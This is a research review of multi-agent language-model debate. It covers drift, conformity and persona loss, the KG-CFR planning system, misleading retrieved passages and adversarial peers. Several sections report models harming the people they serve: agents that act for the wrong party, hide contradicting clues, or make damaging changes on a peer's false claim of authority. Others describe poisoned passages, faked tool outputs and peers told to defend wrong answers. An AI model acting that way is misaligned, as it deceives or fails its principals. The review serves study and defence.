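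In many panels, accuracy kept falling from the first round to the second. Agents made more harmful changes than beneficial ones, and some that had kept a correct answer in the first round abandoned it in the second. Wynn and colleagues then told agents that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer. The promised payoff did not significantly reduce harmful changes, which increased in many cases.

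### Repetition and drift

In *Stay Focused*, Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025) examined what happens after agents agree. Three agents with expert personas, such as a lawyer, discussed each task for seven turns and voted on a solution after every turn. The agents mostly ran on Llama-3.1-70B. In 99% of cases, they first agreed within two turns, leaving at least five turns with little to settle.

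The researchers score each solution from 0 to 1 and record how the score changes:

FOCUS in turn r = (score after turn r) − (score after turn r − 1)

The sum of these score changes is the last score minus the first, because the intermediate scores cancel. A negative sum means problem drift. A debate that goes from right to wrong and back has drifted and then recovered, so its sum is zero.

| Task | Improved by turn seven | Worsened by turn seven |
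|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (questions needing several steps) | 3.7% | 5.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 4.0% | 8.7% |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 6.1% | 11.8% |
| XSum (summaries) | 37.9% | 54.1% |
| WMT19 (translation) | 13.2% | 69.9% |

On MMLU-Pro, the later turns corrected 45 of 1,119 answers and changed 97 from right to wrong, a net loss of 4.65 percentage points. The much higher drift rates for summaries and translations are less worrying, because Becker and colleagues scored these texts by their similarity to a reference text and counted any fall in score as drift. A harmless change of wording can therefore count as drift.

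Eight people then read excerpts from 170 drifting debates. The most common problem, in 60 excerpts, was lack of progress, which includes repetition and circular discussion. Poor feedback, such as excessive criticism, appeared in 45, and unclear contributions, such as overanalysis, in 43. Repetition alone can't lower a score, because the score changes only if the answer does. Becker and colleagues observed that agents with nothing new to discuss tended to suggest small changes to a finished solution, and some of these made it worse. The study had no control in which each agent kept revising alone, so it is unclear how many answers would have changed without debate.

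Detecting drift without an answer key was difficult. A model that compared consecutive solutions caught 57% of the drift on MMLU-Pro, but only 15% of its alarms were correct. Using the answer key to identify drift and rerunning the affected turn once reduced the number of drifting debates from about 49 to 36 out of 373.

### Losing a role

Agents can also lose the persona they started with. Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024), in *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, tested this with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model now several generations old. They gave agents national personas and asked them survey questions about international relations. Each agent answered privately, joined a five-agent discussion, and then answered privately again.

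The two private answers let the researchers separate three kinds of inconstancy. In conformity, the opinion an agent expresses in the discussion matches its peers' but differs from both of its private answers. In confabulation, its final private answer matches neither its first answer nor anything anyone proposed. In impersonation, it speaks as someone of a different nationality, for example by writing "As a French agent" when its persona is Brazilian.

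Some groups were told to collaborate, and others to debate and stand firm. Confabulation affected 15.59% of final opinions after debate and 8.85% after collaboration. Impersonation occurred in 3.12% of debate messages and 0.26% of collaborative ones, often just after a mention of the other nationality. Telling agents to defend their opinions therefore made them less consistent by both measures.

The private answers also suggest that pressure from peers explains only some of the changes. In debates where one agent disagreed with four others, 53% of the dissenters later gave a different private answer, but so did 46% of the majority. Even in groups that began unanimous, 29% of agents changed their answers. Some agents due to speak first changed their position after seeing only their peers' identities, before anyone had given an opinion.

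Role drift is easier to recognize in a negotiation, where each agent represents a different side. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) ran more than 2,500 conversations, most of them between a customer agent and a seller agent. Sometimes an agent, usually the customer, began to speak for the other side. In one hotel booking, the customer agent proposed a package as though it worked for the hotel, and the hotel's agent accepted it.

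The rate of these failures ranged from 5% to 70% depending on the model and setting, and they typically appeared after seven or more turns. Reasoning models echoed their partners in 32.7% of conversations at low reasoning effort and 32.9% at high effort. About 93% of conversations ended in a deal, so a developer who checked only for completed transactions would miss the problem. Telling the customer agent in its prompt to serve only the customer's interests reduced the failures but did not eliminate them.

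Agents may lose their roles because the original instructions carry less weight as the conversation grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes earlier work that found significant drift within eight rounds and proposed this explanation. Drift still occurs in newer models. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organizations in long coding sessions and found substantial drift in some, while at least one hardly changed. Compressing the conversation history did not reliably restore the original persona.

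### Conceding a point and keeping the answer

An agent that concedes a point in a long debate may still keep its answer. In the opinion debates that Qian ran with 2026 models, agents rarely changed their answers, but their tone varied widely. They reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies when instructed to seek common ground, and in 10% to 19% when instructed to stress-test each position.

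In one exchange, two models rejected the claim that university matters more for boys than for girls. One challenged the other's argument that university is a fundamental right. The second model accepted the criticism and rewrote its reasons, but kept its answer. This is useful progress that a count of changed answers would not show. Because a model can accept criticism and still keep its answer, polite agreement in a transcript is weak evidence that an agent has changed its position.

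In *Bias in the Mirror*, Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis (2025) measured how a debate affects an agent that only reads it. Two copies of a model argued for and against a statement over four turns, and a third copy rated its agreement with the statement from −10 to 10 before and after reading the debate. In "biased" debates, the copy defending the model's initial opinion had instructions to argue badly.

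| Model | Shift after rewording the question | Shift after a fair debate | Shift after a biased debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.09 | 2.49 | 3.39 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 1.85 | 4.79 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.28 | 3.45 | 3.60 |
| Smaller Llama 3.1 | 0.34 | 8.82 | 8.91 |
| Qwen2 72B | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.05 |

Mistral Large moved much further when its initial opinion had a poor defender, so the quality of the arguments seems to have affected it. The smaller Llama moved almost nine points in both cases, while the arguments moved Qwen2 less than rewording the question did. Rennard and colleagues interpret small shifts as signs of entrenched bias. But a model that has already considered the arguments should hardly move, and some of the statements were nonsense, such as that drawing circles is healthier than drawing triangles.

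### When debate improves answers

Debate sometimes helps a great deal. In the knight, knave and spy puzzles that Wu and colleagues used, debate raised the share of puzzles a panel solved completely from 17.3% to 69.3% with four characters, and from 3.3% to 36.0% with eight. The average agent's accuracy also rose, from 35.3% to 77.1% with four characters and from 22.7% to 44.9% with eight.

These puzzles suit debate because agents can check each proposed role against the characters' statements. If one agent calls Rachel a knight, another can point out that her statement would then be false. Agents also solved the whole puzzle first and then examined one character at a time, which may have helped. The experiment had no control in which agents did this alone, so the gains could come partly from extra reasoning rather than from the exchange of arguments.

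The strength of the individual models mattered most. In an analysis of 745 debates, a panel that started 10 points more accurate ended about 6 points more accurate, other things being equal. Larger panels also did better, but a second pass through all the characters had no significant effect.

Stronger models were also better at breaking from a wrong majority. When agents began a round in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash switched to the right answer 34.4% of the time and GPT-5 mini 30.0%, compared with 3.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in one of its panels. These switches were rare, but they had the strongest positive link with the panel's final accuracy.

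Debate may also help when agents have information that the decision-maker lacks. Qian cites a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues in which debate improved a judge's answers when the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. Wynn and colleagues' panels lacked this advantage because every agent received the same question and had only its training to rely on.

### An agent with a position it should abandon

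Suppose a hospital uses a panel of agents to choose between two infusion pumps, X and Y, and the system instructs one agent to argue for X. In the fourth turn, another agent presents a test report showing that X gives the wrong dose when its battery is low. Switching to Y would give the first agent a better answer, but a test of role drift would record the switch as a failure. The agent could stay in its role by insisting that X is safe, but it would then mislead the panel.

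The right behaviour depends on what the role is for. An advocate can be useful when a separate judge needs to hear the best case for each pump. In that case, the agent should admit the fault and continue with any honest arguments that remain, such as a lower price or easier repairs. The judge also needs to know that the agent was instructed to argue for X, because the judge may otherwise mistake its persistence for confidence in X.

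A fixed position does more damage when the agents vote. Suppose three agents each choose the better pump 80% of the time, independently of one another. Their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If one agent must vote for the worse pump, the majority is right only when both others are, which happens 64% of the time. Requiring that agent to vote for the better pump instead raises the figure to 96%, because only one of the others has to be right. When the system assigns the position at random, the average is 80%, the same as for a single agent.

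The survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) distinguishes an agent's background (what it knows and the viewpoint it argues from) from its stance (the position it must defend). A hospital that wants a nurse's view of the pumps can give an agent a nurse's background without assigning it a stance. If the hospital wants an advocate, it can assign a stance for the debate only and collect the agent's vote separately, as Baltaji and colleagues did with their private answers.

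The advocate's own vote may still be unreliable, because Batra and colleagues found that models give extra weight to text labelled as their own. A fresh copy that has argued for neither pump could read the debate and vote instead, though some models in the experiment by Rennard and colleagues were also easy to sway in that role. Retrieved documents that help the agent stay in its role would not resolve the conflict, because they could also make it keep supporting X after the test report.

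An agent booking a hotel for a customer should keep serving the customer even when the hotel makes a good argument. It should still accept factual evidence. If no room is available within the customer's budget, the agent should tell the customer so, which corrects its answer without changing its role.

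## Grounding and a private planning buffer

An agent that must keep its role while accepting new facts needs something to check its peers' messages against. Grounding provides this by tying the agent's statements to retrieved documents or fixed principles. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a collection of texts and adds matching passages to the prompt before the model replies. A private planning buffer lets the agent work out its reply in text that the other agents never see.

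The effect of grounding depends on what the agent retrieves. If an agent is choosing between two infusion pumps, a test report can correct its answer. A principle such as "put patient safety before cost" can protect the agent against role drift, but the agent can't use it to determine which pump is safer.

Hussain and Nielbo suggest that evidence should help because an agent facing a unanimous group otherwise has only its own answer and the group's. An instruction can change how much weight the agent gives each answer, but it can't help the agent tell which is right. In their tests, only asking models to work out the answer first improved both resistance and receptivity. On the MMLU subjects where models could usually do this, resistance rose by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. On harder science questions and factual recall, reasoning raised one but lowered the other. A relevant document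 might supply the missing information in those cases, but Hussain and Nielbo did not test retrieval.

### How KG-CFR prepares a reply

Masłowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Decoupling Thought from Speech*, combined grounding with private planning in a system called Knowledge-Grounded Counterfactual Reasoning (KG-CFR). The researchers, at Warsaw University of Technology, believe that agents lose their way in long debates because a single prompt has to hold retrieved texts, strategic instructions and the whole conversation, which start to conflict. Their system divides the work between a planner and a speaker. It follows four steps before each public reply:

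1. The planner predicts the strongest objection that the opponents could raise, combining their claims. The reasoning is "counterfactual" because nobody has raised this objection yet.
2. The program searches the agent's store of principles for ones that bear on the objection.
3. The planner writes a private strategy. It identifies the opposing claim to attack, the claim's weakness and the likely response, and decides whether to counter, change direction or concede.
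4. The speaker receives the strategy in plain language at the very end of its prompt, marked as an urgent override, and writes the reply.

Suppose an agent is debating how to respond to a blackout, and its principles forbid sacrificing one group for another. Its planner predicts that the opponents will propose cutting power to one district to keep the hospitals running. The planner retrieves the principle against sacrifice and plans to propose brief power cuts that rotate among all districts. The speaker then argues for rotation.

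The strategy comes last because models tend to give extra weight to the beginning and end of a long prompt. The full system also turns off the speaker's own retrieval, so the retrieved principles reach the speaker only through the strategy.

The search drops common words and uses the five longest that remain. It would reduce the sentence "The emergency committee recommends temporarily sacrificing hospital power" to "temporarily", "sacrificing", "recommends", "emergency" and "committee", losing "hospital" and "power". Masłowski and Chudziak acknowledge that choosing words by length is a weak substitute for recognizing the important terms, but chose it because it needs little computation.

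### The crisis debates

Masłowski and Chudziak tested KG-CFR in an environment they call Dynamic Resource Allocation under Uncertainty (DRAU). Three agents debate how to handle a blackout, a biological containment crisis or an orbital strike. One agent tries to keep as much of the core system running as possible, one vetoes any plan that sacrifices someone as a means to an end, and one puts order first. Their policies are incompatible, so the debate has no shared answer.

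During the debate, a program introduces four kinds of disturbance: lost information, cascading failures, forced trade-offs and personal attacks. All the agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model from 2025. The researchers compared three versions of the system.

| Version | Private planner | Planner retrieves principles | Speaker retrieves principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | No | Yes |
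| Ungrounded planner | Yes | No | Yes |
| Full KG-CFR | Yes | Yes | No |

Each version ran 30 times in each crisis, for 270 debates in total. A language model judged the clarity, cogency and relevance of the arguments. The researchers counted a quality drop as severe if the judge's score fell by at least 0.20 from one turn to the next when a disturbance arrived. They also measured how closely the agents' public replies matched their assigned principles. Each cell in the next table gives the results for the baseline, the ungrounded planner and full KG-CFR, in that order.

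| Crisis | Judged quality | Runs with a severe drop, out of 30 | Adherence to principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout | 0.699 / 0.695 / 0.830 | 24 / 25 / 0 | 0.400 / 0.388 / 0.397 |
| Biological containment | 0.692 / 0.676 / 0.816 | 26 / 24 / 2 | 0.330 / 0.327 / 0.358 |
| Orbital strike | 0.693 / 0.694 / 0.820 | 25 / 23 / 2 | 0.327 / 0.273 / 0.379 |

Overall, judged quality rose from 0.694 with the baseline to 0.822 with full KG-CFR. Severe drops occurred in 75 of 90 baseline runs, 72 of 90 with the ungrounded planner, and 4 of 90 with the full system. These differences are large and appear in all three crises.

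Adherence to principles improved much less. It did not improve in the blackout, where the full system scored 0.397 and the baseline 0.400. A system meant to keep agents faithful to their principles should have had a clearer effect on this measure than on general argument quality.

### Two changes at once

Adding a private planner without grounding did not significantly change clarity, cogency or relevance compared with the baseline. This planner also placed its strategy last in the speaker's prompt, so placing it there was not enough to improve the debate either.

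Masłowski and Chudziak therefore credit grounding in their discussion, but in their conclusion they mainly credit the separation of thought from speech. But the baseline was already grounded, because its speaker retrieved principles from the same kind of store. The full system differs from the ungrounded planner both in giving retrieved principles to the planner and in removing retrieval from the speaker.

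The gain could come from the planner making better use of the principles than the speaker did, or from the speaker writing better when its prompt contains fewer documents. Testing a version in which both planner and speaker retrieve principles, and another in which neither does, would help separate these explanations. If the version without any retrieval also scored about 0.82, having fewer documents in the speaker's prompt would be enough to explain the gain.

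There is some evidence that a speaker's access to retrieval affects how well its claims are supported. *LabourCrew* (2026) describes agents that argue for a worker and an employer in labour-law cases. In one version, both advocates could search for evidence themselves. In an otherwise identical version, they could cite only what a separate planner had placed in a shared ledger, and they made far fewer unsupported claims. They may still give way to a bad argument, however, so the comparison supports only part of the case for KG-CFR.

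KG-CFR's planner also has to find relevant principles before it can use a predicted objection. Masłowski and Chudziak acknowledge that this requirement may favour runs where retrieval worked well.

### An index with two readings

To measure how a debate deteriorates, Masłowski and Chudziak combine two quantities, each standardized so that they can share a scale:

degradation index = repetition − interaction

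The index should rise with repetition and fall with engagement between the agents. It was 1.09 higher with full KG-CFR than with the baseline, which by the formula means more degradation.

The average interaction score rose from about 0.48 with the baseline to 0.62 with the full system, which should have lowered the index under the formula. The index rose instead, so if it uses the same interaction score, repetition must have increased by more than one standard deviation.

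Masłowski and Chudziak instead interpret the higher index as a sign that agents were more firmly anchored in their principles. This is possible, since an agent that keeps returning to its principles may well repeat itself. But the index also fell relative to the baseline during the debate, with a difference in slope of 0.364. If a high index means anchoring, the full system was better than the baseline on average but worsened relative to it over time. If it means degradation, the opposite is true of both results.

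The judge's scores are also weak evidence that KG-CFR protects agents from gradual deterioration. Such a defence should help more as a debate continues, but the full system's advantage in clarity, cogency and relevance shrank with each turn. Masłowski and Chudziak describe an immediate advantage followed by a stable plateau, which may still be a real improvement in how agents argue.

They also compared the private strategy with the public reply by converting each text to a list of numbers and measuring how similar the lists were. Similarity was 0.768 with the full system and 0.750 with the ungrounded planner. Any two texts about the same blackout will be somewhat alike. A permutation test would show how much similarity the topic alone produces by pairing each strategy with replies from other turns, but the researchers had not saved the records they needed to run it.

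### How far to trust the judge

Most of the evidence for KG-CFR depends on a language-model judge. On 200 arguments that people had already rated, the judge's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.376, so a linear fit would explain only about 14% of the variation in those ratings. The judge's average error was 0.188, almost as large as the 0.20 drop that counts as severe.

Random error in the judge's scores can't easily explain why the number of runs with severe drops fell from 75 to 4, because it would affect every version. The average quality improvement of 0.128 can also be real, even though it is smaller than the judge's typical error, because random errors tend to cancel over many turns. Averaging would not remove a consistent bias, however. If the judge gives higher scores to replies that follow an orderly plan, the full system will score higher even if its arguments are no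 sounder.

Two experts, who did not know which version they were reading, examined 15 of the 270 debates and agreed with the judge about severe deterioration. Their agreement supports the judge's assessment of the worst cases, but 15 debates are too few to confirm an average difference of 0.128.

An agent can also keep a steady score while responding badly to a disturbance. Lost information or a cascading failure may require it to change its policy. If it ignored the news and kept arguing fluently, its score might not drop even though its advice got worse. Because these debates have no correct answer, the scores can't distinguish harmful persistence from justified persistence.

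### Personal attacks and equivalence testing

Masłowski and Chudziak did not expect KG-CFR to help against personal attacks, because the retrieved principles contain nothing that would reduce the effect of an insult. They used the attacks as a negative control, a condition in which a treatment should make no difference. Supporting this prediction required evidence that the full system and the baseline behaved alike.

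An ordinary significance test can't provide it. The test assumes that two systems are equal and checks whether the data contradict that assumption, so a small or noisy experiment may find no significant difference even when a real one exists.

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the true difference is at least as large as a chosen margin in either direction, and checks whether the data rule this out. Researchers set the margin beforehand as the smallest difference they would consider important. The usual procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), tests each direction separately. Both tests must succeed, so the larger of the two p-values decides the result.

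Suppose the full system scores 0.02 higher than the baseline, with a standard error of 0.0175, and the equivalence margin is 0.05. The test statistic for the upper limit is (0.05 − 0.02)/0.0175 = 1.71, with a p-value of about 0.043. For the lower limit it is (0.02 + 0.05)/0.0175 = 4, with a far smaller p-value. The larger p-value is below 0.05, so the systems count as equivalent. With a margin of 0.04, the upper-limit statistic falls to 1.14 and its p-value rises to about 0.13, so the same data do not establish equivalence.

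Masłowski and Chudziak report a p-value of 0.043 for the interaction score under personal attack, but they do not state the margin they used. The margin matters because the full system's interaction score was 0.10 to 0.18 higher than the baseline's across the three crises. Either that advantage mostly disappeared when agents came under personal attack, or the margin was wide enough that an advantage of this size counted as unimportant.

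Even a convincing equivalence result would not show that the agents withstood the insults, because both systems might have coped equally badly. To find out, the researchers would need to compare each system's behaviour with and without the attacks, using measures such as how often it gave up a sound position. The result also covers only one measure, so the agents might have differed in other ways.

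Masłowski and Chudziak acknowledge that their system lacks protection against emotional disturbances, and they leave sophisticated psychological attacks to future work. They also note that planning delays every turn, which rules out real-time use, and that they did not test the system with more than three agents. Hostility prolonged debates in earlier experiments, so a developer worried about abusive peers would need a separate defence.

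### Identity retrieval before KG-CFR

KG-CFR's store of principles comes from an earlier method, identity retrieval-augmented generation. In *ID-RAG*, Platnick, Bengueddache and colleagues (2025) separate an agent's identity from its memories of events, because they expect accumulating memories to dilute its beliefs and values. They store the identity as a graph, a set of linked facts such as "Alice is politically conservative". At each step, the agent combines its latest observation with relevant memories, uses the result to search the graph, and adds the facts it finds to its prompt before acting.

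They tested this in a simulated election with two candidates (Alice and Bob), two voters, and an agent that spread disinformation about Alice. The simulation covered seven hours, and they ran each condition four times. Every hour, the candidates took a 20-question quiz about their own identities, scored by how closely their answers resembled the correct ones.

With GPT-4o mini, identity retrieval raised Alice's score in the last hour from 0.51 to 0.58 and Bob's from 0.52 to 0.60. These gains are modest, and agents with identity retrieval had an advantage on the quiz because they could search the graph while answering. They may still forget their political views during an argument.

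GPT-4.1 also rated how well each action suited the candidate's identity. Identity retrieval improved Alice's ratings with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but putting her whole identity in the prompt improved them more. Her graph had only 17 nodes, so there was little need to search it. With GPT-4o mini, though, the simulation ran faster with identity retrieval. It took 218 minutes on average, compared with 409 when the prompt included the whole identity and 524 with neither, mainly because agents spent less time in circular conversations.

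Agents running on Qwen2.5-7B scored about 9 out of 10 in every condition even though they were often stuck in repetitive conversations, so a high rating did not guarantee sensible behaviour. The measures also don't show whether the disinformation agent changed anyone's mind, so the experiment is evidence about how well agents remember a persona more than about how well they resist persuasion.

### Philosophers and their keywords

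Three months before KG-CFR, *Heterogeneous Debate Engine* (Masłowski and Chudziak, 2026) gave agents the identities of philosophers such as Kant and Mill. The agents debated the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever would save five people and kill one. Each agent had an identity graph and a filter that removed retrieved statements that conflicted with its core beliefs. Each also had a "weakness map", a fixed list of weak points in the opposing schools of thought. This map filled part of the role that KG-CFR later gave to its planner, but it did not adapt to what opponents had just argued.

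The researchers tested four versions on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The table shows the share of turns in which agents applied their own philosophy correctly and the share in which they referred to their opponents' philosophy.

| Version | Own philosophy | Opponents' philosophy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| With identity retrieval | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| With the weakness map | 0.79 | 0.40 |
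| With both | 1.00 | 0.45 |

Identity retrieval had the larger effect on an agent's own philosophy, and the weakness map had the larger effect on engagement with opponents. But there were only eight debates, and the scoring relied on keywords. A turn counted as correct if it contained at least two terms from the philosopher's framework, such as "duty" and "categorical imperative" for Kant. An agent whose prompt is full of Kant's vocabulary will tend to use it, even if its reasoning is wrong or it abandons Kant's position.

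In a related part of the study, for example, a single tutor with ordinary retrieval over the philosophers' texts defended pulling the lever on Kantian grounds, which Masłowski and Chudziak consider a basic misreading of Kant. None of the students who read the tutor's explanation noticed the problem.

In the fourth of ten turns, the researchers introduced one of several complications. In one, which they call a character-based attack, they pointed out that tyrants had claimed to serve the greater good and asked whether utilitarian logic might justify atrocities. This is a reasonable objection to a theory and does not insult the agent defending it, so the test provides little evidence of how agents respond to provocation.

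All four versions stayed on philosophically relevant topics in every turn after the complication, again judged by keywords. Grounding agents in an identity may have kept their vocabulary distinct, but it could not improve their coherence on this measure because ordinary retrieval already had a perfect score.

### When a peer contradicts the evidence

Most experiments on retrieval in debates don't include a peer that is trying to mislead. *Tool-MAD* (2026) gives each debater a different search tool and reports gains of up to 35% over other debate systems, on tasks that include fact-checking. *R-Debater* (2025) retrieves earlier arguments to help an agent keep a consistent stance over several turns, though this consistency could be a fault if the stance is wrong. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025) acknowledges that its evidence-based system was not thoroughly tested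 against adversarial opponents or poisoned evidence.

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests this more directly by having teammates accuse agents of mistakes in correct work. In one task, a teammate claims that the compliance team requires a payment program to wait no more than two seconds for a reply, but admits that the written policy has not arrived. The project's records, however, show that a legitimate payment can take 29.4 seconds and that the only two-second guidance concerns a different setting.

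Across the experiment, this kind of appeal to authority led agents to take a damaging action 45.89% of the time. In the payment task, Qwen-3.8-Max checked the records, called the claim secondhand and asked for the written policy. MiniMax-M2.7 read about the 29.4-second payment and made the change anyway. GPT-5.6-Sol accepted the two-second limit before its helper agent examined the evidence, then told the helper to implement it without debating the policy.

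All of these agents had access to the evidence, but access alone did not protect them. The order of work may have mattered for GPT-5.6-Sol, which settled on a plan before anyone had consulted the records. A planning stage that requires an agent to find evidence for a peer's claim before accepting it might prevent this, but it would not have helped MiniMax, which had already read the relevant record.

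When two claims conflict, models' answers depend partly on the sources of those claims. Shapira and colleagues tested four 2026 models from OpenAI and Anthropic by having a user support one wrong answer and a separate source support another. When the models changed their answers, they usually sided with the source if it appeared more trustworthy than the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of past accuracy.

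That tendency is useful if the source is genuine, but a peer can fake a source. Models were especially swayed by false answers that appeared to come from a lookup tool, and most were swayed almost as much when a user only said that the tool had returned the answer. A dishonest peer could therefore gain much of a document's influence by claiming to have consulted it. Developers can make this harder by having the system attach the original passage, so an agent does not have to rely on a peer's account of it.

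### Privacy does not remove influence

An agent with a private planning buffer still reads its peers' messages, even though they can't see its plan. In many of the answer changes that Batra and colleagues studied, the agent favoured its new answer before it wrote anything. A planner that reads the same messages could commit to an answer just as early and then justify it in the buffer.

Privacy might still help if agents give in mainly to please whoever will read their answer. Shapira and colleagues tested this by telling models either that the user would see their answer or that only an independent grader would. A user's false claim influenced the models about equally in both cases. The experiment tested pressure from users rather than peers, but it suggests that hiding agents' answers from their peers would not be enough to stop them from giving in.

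In tests of nine models, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that private and public answers can also differ (*Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*). They gave each agent some of the clues to a problem, so the team had to pool them to be sure of the answer. In each round, an agent posted a recommendation and could share one clue. The researchers also asked for its answer in a separate query that no other agent would see.

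They recorded three rates. The withholding rate, c, is how often an agent that privately disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer. The internalization rate, a, is how often that agent's private answer then changes to match what it said. The net correction rate, γ, is how much more often visible dissent moves agents from a wrong answer to a right one than the reverse.

In their mathematical model, a correct minority grows only if the corrections it prompts outnumber the members it loses to the majority:

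(1 − c) × γ > c × a

Rearranging gives a critical withholding rate:

c* = γ / (γ + a)

If γ is 0.2 and a is 0.6, the critical rate is 0.2/0.8, or 25%, and the minority shrinks when agents withhold their dissent more often than that. If a falls to 0.2, the critical rate rises to 50%. A private stage can therefore help if it lowers a by helping agents keep their own view, but they also need to voice it to the team.

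The experiments suggest that private thought doesn't reliably do this. Reasoning models, whose reasoning is also hidden from their peers, often stated their dissent but frequently internalized the majority's answer. They tended to share clues that supported their own answer and withhold clues that contradicted it. Turning reasoning off reduced internalization and increased the benefit of discussion.

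This conflicts with Hussain and Nielbo's finding that reasoning can help, perhaps because the tasks differ. An agent can check an MMLU answer by deriving it, but it can't derive the answer to these problems from an incomplete set of clues. KG-CFR's planner also differs from ordinary reasoning because it receives retrieved principles and a fixed set of steps. It would be worth testing whether that structure leads agents to reveal evidence against their own position. A planner designed to defeat objections might have the opposite effect.

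### Documents that mislead

Retrieved text can be wrong. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave honest agents false passages written by a language model and presented as extra information. They tested Llama 3.3 70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS 120B on commonsense, moral and factual questions. A false passage relevant to the question lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points. Irrelevant or empty passages usually lowered it by no more than 6 points, so most of the loss came from the false claims rather than the extra text.

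In each debate, one, two or all three agents received the false passage. Becker and colleagues compared each debate with a vote taken without discussion, in which the same number of the three answers came from a misled model. When one agent was misled, debate was never significantly better than voting alone, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse. When two or three agents were misled, debate did better than voting alone in many cases, by up to 24 points when the debate ended with a vote. Even after debate, panels in which all three agents were misled scored well below a single agent that had seen no passage.

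The agent given the false document did damage because it disagreed with other agents more often, not because it was unusually persuasive. When other agents disagreed with it, they adopted its answer no more often than they adopted a dissenting answer from an agent without the document. They adopted its answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last, compared with at most 17% when it spoke first.

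True information also spreads through a panel. On the commonsense questions, giving a true passage to one agent produced 48% to 81% of the gain from giving it to all three, while giving a false passage to one agent produced 25% to 28% of the corresponding loss. This difference was smaller on the factual questions and absent for GLM, so a panel can't be relied on to favour true passages over false ones.

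These debates used the passages that two other models had confirmed as misleading, which were also the most harmful. Typical retrieval errors would probably do less damage. But a deliberate attacker would choose effective passages, as would anyone able to alter the store of principles that KG-CFR treats as fixed. Masłowski and Chudziak note that their speaker depends entirely on what the planner retrieves, so it cannot independently detect a bad entry.

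Becker and colleagues also added a sentence warning agents that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had the false passage, the warning significantly raised accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and question set, by up to 18 points under voting. When the passage was true or absent, accuracy changed by between −6 and +3 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant. The warning may still lower accuracy slightly in these cases, but it did not make the agents reject true passages wholesale.

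## Who sits on the panel: diverse models, structure and checking roles

Grounding and private planning change how an agent prepares a reply. A developer can also choose which models join the panel, which messages each agent reads, and whether to assign any agent to check the others. These choices carry a risk, because any channel that lets peers correct an agent also lets a bad peer mislead it.

*Combating Adversarial Attacks with Multi-Agent Debate* (Chern, Fan and Liu, 2024) was an early test of whether a harmful or a harmless agent has the stronger influence on the other. Pairs of agents received requests known to elicit toxic replies, such as one asking how to install card readers on cash machines. One pair consisted of a Llama 2 agent with weakened safety training and a prompt that encouraged harmful replies, and an ordinary Llama 2 agent told to be harmless. A classifier scored every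 reply for toxicity from 0 to 1.

Over two rounds, the harmful agent's average score fell from 0.620 to 0.426, while the harmless agent's rose from 0.279 to 0.358. When the harmful agent reconsidered alone, its score fell only to 0.527, so about half of the improvement depended on the peer. Chern and colleagues conclude that the benefit from honest peers outweighs the harm from a poisoned one.

One of their GPT-3 pairs is a clear exception. The toxicity of an agent with no instruction to be harmless rose from 0.198 to 0.671 after it debated a harmful peer, and the peer became more toxic too. The instruction to be harmless may have protected the agents in the other pairs.

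### Replacing one model on a panel

*Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) compared the two influences on problems with checkable answers. Three agents answered each problem and then revised their answers four times. The main test used 262 hard competition mathematics problems, and the researchers ran each panel three times.

The first panel had three copies of Llama-3.1-70B. In the second, gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, replaced one copy and answered honestly. In the third, gpt-oss-120b was an adversarial agent. It received a wrong answer, made by altering the right one, and instructions to defend it briefly without checking it or expressing doubt.

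The researchers measured the first revision with this rate:

Harmful-revision rate = (changed answers that end wrong) ÷ (all changed answers)

The rate counts changes from one wrong answer to another as well as changes from right to wrong. On the price question, where the correct answer is B, an agent that moves from C to D raises the rate, although that is not a harmful change in the sense used so far.

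| Panel | Answers changed at first revision | Harmful-revision rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Llama | 12.3% | 89.1% | 41.8% |
| Two Llama, honest gpt-oss | 42.2% | 35.2% | 71.1% |
| Two Llama, adversarial gpt-oss | 44.2% | 90.0% | 21.8% |

Accuracy is averaged over individual agents, and all three panels started at about 44%. The number of recorded answers is consistent with counting only the two Llama agents, so the rise to 71.1% is not due only to the new agent's own accuracy.

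The harmful-revision rate does not reflect most of the adversary's damage. It was already 89.1% without the adversary, so it had little room to rise. But the Llama agents changed their answers far more often with an adversary present. Revisions that ended in a wrong answer made up 11.0% of all answers in the first panel and 39.8% in the third.

Other models showed smaller effects in the same direction. Adding an honest gpt-oss-120b to a GPT-4.1 panel lowered the harmful-revision rate from 73.6% to 58.8% and raised final accuracy from 74.8% to 81.4%. On school mathematics, an honest 2-billion-parameter Gemma model raised the accuracy of 1-billion-parameter Llama agents from 40.1% to 43.7%.

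Nilayam and colleagues attribute these gains to diversity, but gpt-oss-120b may simply be better at mathematics than Llama-3.1-70B. A stronger Llama model might have helped as much. Wynn and colleagues found that mixing in a weaker model often lowered accuracy, so diversity alone is probably not enough to improve it.

### How likely must an attack be before the new model does harm?

A developer who adds an outside model may not know whether someone has compromised it. Nilayam and colleagues compare two quantities. The bonus is the improvement that an honest newcomer brings over the original panel, and the penalty is the loss that an adversarial one causes. If the newcomer is adversarial with probability q, adding it helps on average when:

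(1 − q) × bonus > q × penalty

Rearranging gives the break-even probability:

q* = bonus / (bonus + penalty)

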